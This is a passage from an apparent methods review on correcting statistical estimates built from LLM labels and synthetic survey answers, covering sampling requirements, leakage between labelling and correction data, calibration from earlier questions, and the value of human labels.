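The largest gains are greater than expected from the theory. To halve the error in a large sample, the model's output must account for at least half of the variation in the real residuals. Labels that are 80% accurate on balanced classes account for roughly 36% of that variation, or (2 × 0.8 − 1)², and GPT-4o's accuracy on the four outcomes was 74% to 83%. The synthetic texts may account for some of the rest, but part of the gain may come from how the estimators behave in small samples, where the theory does not apply.

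Byun and colleagues report the same conclusions with two weaker models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. Both labelled politeness correctly only about a third of the time in the hedging task, worse than a coin toss. Labels that are usually wrong can still be useful, because β can be negative, but only if the errors are consistent rather than random.

### What the guarantees require

The labelled texts must be a random sample, or a sample with known selection probabilities. If annotators label only posts found by a keyword search, the correction measures the model's error on those posts and applies it to all the others, where the error may differ. Song and colleagues tested this kind of selection with housing data by making expensive homes 2 to 10 times as likely to have a recorded price. Every method they tested gave biased estimates, including the analysis of the recorded prices alone.

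The researcher must also keep the labels used for correction separate from those used to build the model. In another test by Song and colleagues, a prediction model trained partly on the 1,000 labelled homes later used for correction looked more accurate than it was. When its training data included only 1,000 other homes, nominal 90% intervals contained the true value about half the time for three of the four coefficients. A researcher who rewrites a labelling prompt until its output matches the labels on the 200 posts, then uses the same posts to measure its error, risks a milder version of this problem.

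The method of Byun and colleagues also requires each prompt to contain only one real text, because their proof assumes that the synthetic texts are independent of each other. That assumption fails if several prompts share examples, so grounding with five random texts from a small pool, as Timoneda does, would need a different variance formula.

Finally, the human labels have to be right, because a correction carries over any fault in the codebook, as in Halterman and Keith's protest simulation. The correction also fixes only the quantity the researcher estimates. As Hou and Wang note, it can improve an average without changing any generated record, so someone who reuses the synthetic corpus for another question needs a new correction.

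### Borrowing from earlier questions

Two methods from 2026 use past studies to judge how far to trust a model on a new question. In *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, Huang and Wang (2026) return to pooling real and synthetic answers, but limit the number and weight of the synthetic ones. They use earlier questions with plenty of real answers to find how many synthetic answers they can add, and at what weight, before the intervals miss the truth too often. They then apply those limits to new questions. On 235 questions from the World Values Survey, with 10 to 50 real answers each, adding answers from GPT-4o or GPT-5 mini narrowed the intervals by about 34% to 53%, while coverage stayed above the 90% target.

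However, that coverage is an average over questions. Hou and Wang illustrate the problem with a method that covers the truth 99% of the time on nine-tenths of questions and 59% on the rest, averaging 95%. The baseline interval is also unusually wide. For 50 answers on a scale from −1 to 1, Huang and Wang's conservative interval extends at least 0.35 to either side of the estimate before any cut-off at the ends of the scale, even if every respondent gives the same answer. The usual interval extends at most about 0.23. With 10 answers, the conservative interval covers the whole scale. The reduction is therefore a poor measure of the gain over a standard analysis.

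When there is no real data on a new question, Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, measure the gaps between real and synthetic results on earlier questions and use the spread of those gaps to shift and widen the interval for the new question. They tested this on a US election survey that asks people to rate groups from 0 to 100, using 33 earlier results to calibrate. Intervals that treated the synthetic answers as real missed the true averages, while the adjusted intervals were wider and covered them about 85% of the time, as intended. The guarantee weakens the less the new question resembles the earlier ones, and a political shock could make past gaps unreliable.

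The practical value of all these corrections depends on how much time or money each human label takes. In the sarcasm example, the synthetic posts were worth 24 human labels, and the model's labels on real posts were worth 105. At the pace Halterman reports for labelling sentences, a person would need 10 to 15 minutes to produce 24 labels and about an hour to produce 105. Hou and Wang describe a survey experiment in which a tuned correction made the sample about 14% more informative in one dietary setting, while a correction at full weight made it less informative. Gains of that size are worthwhile when each label requires an expert or an interview.
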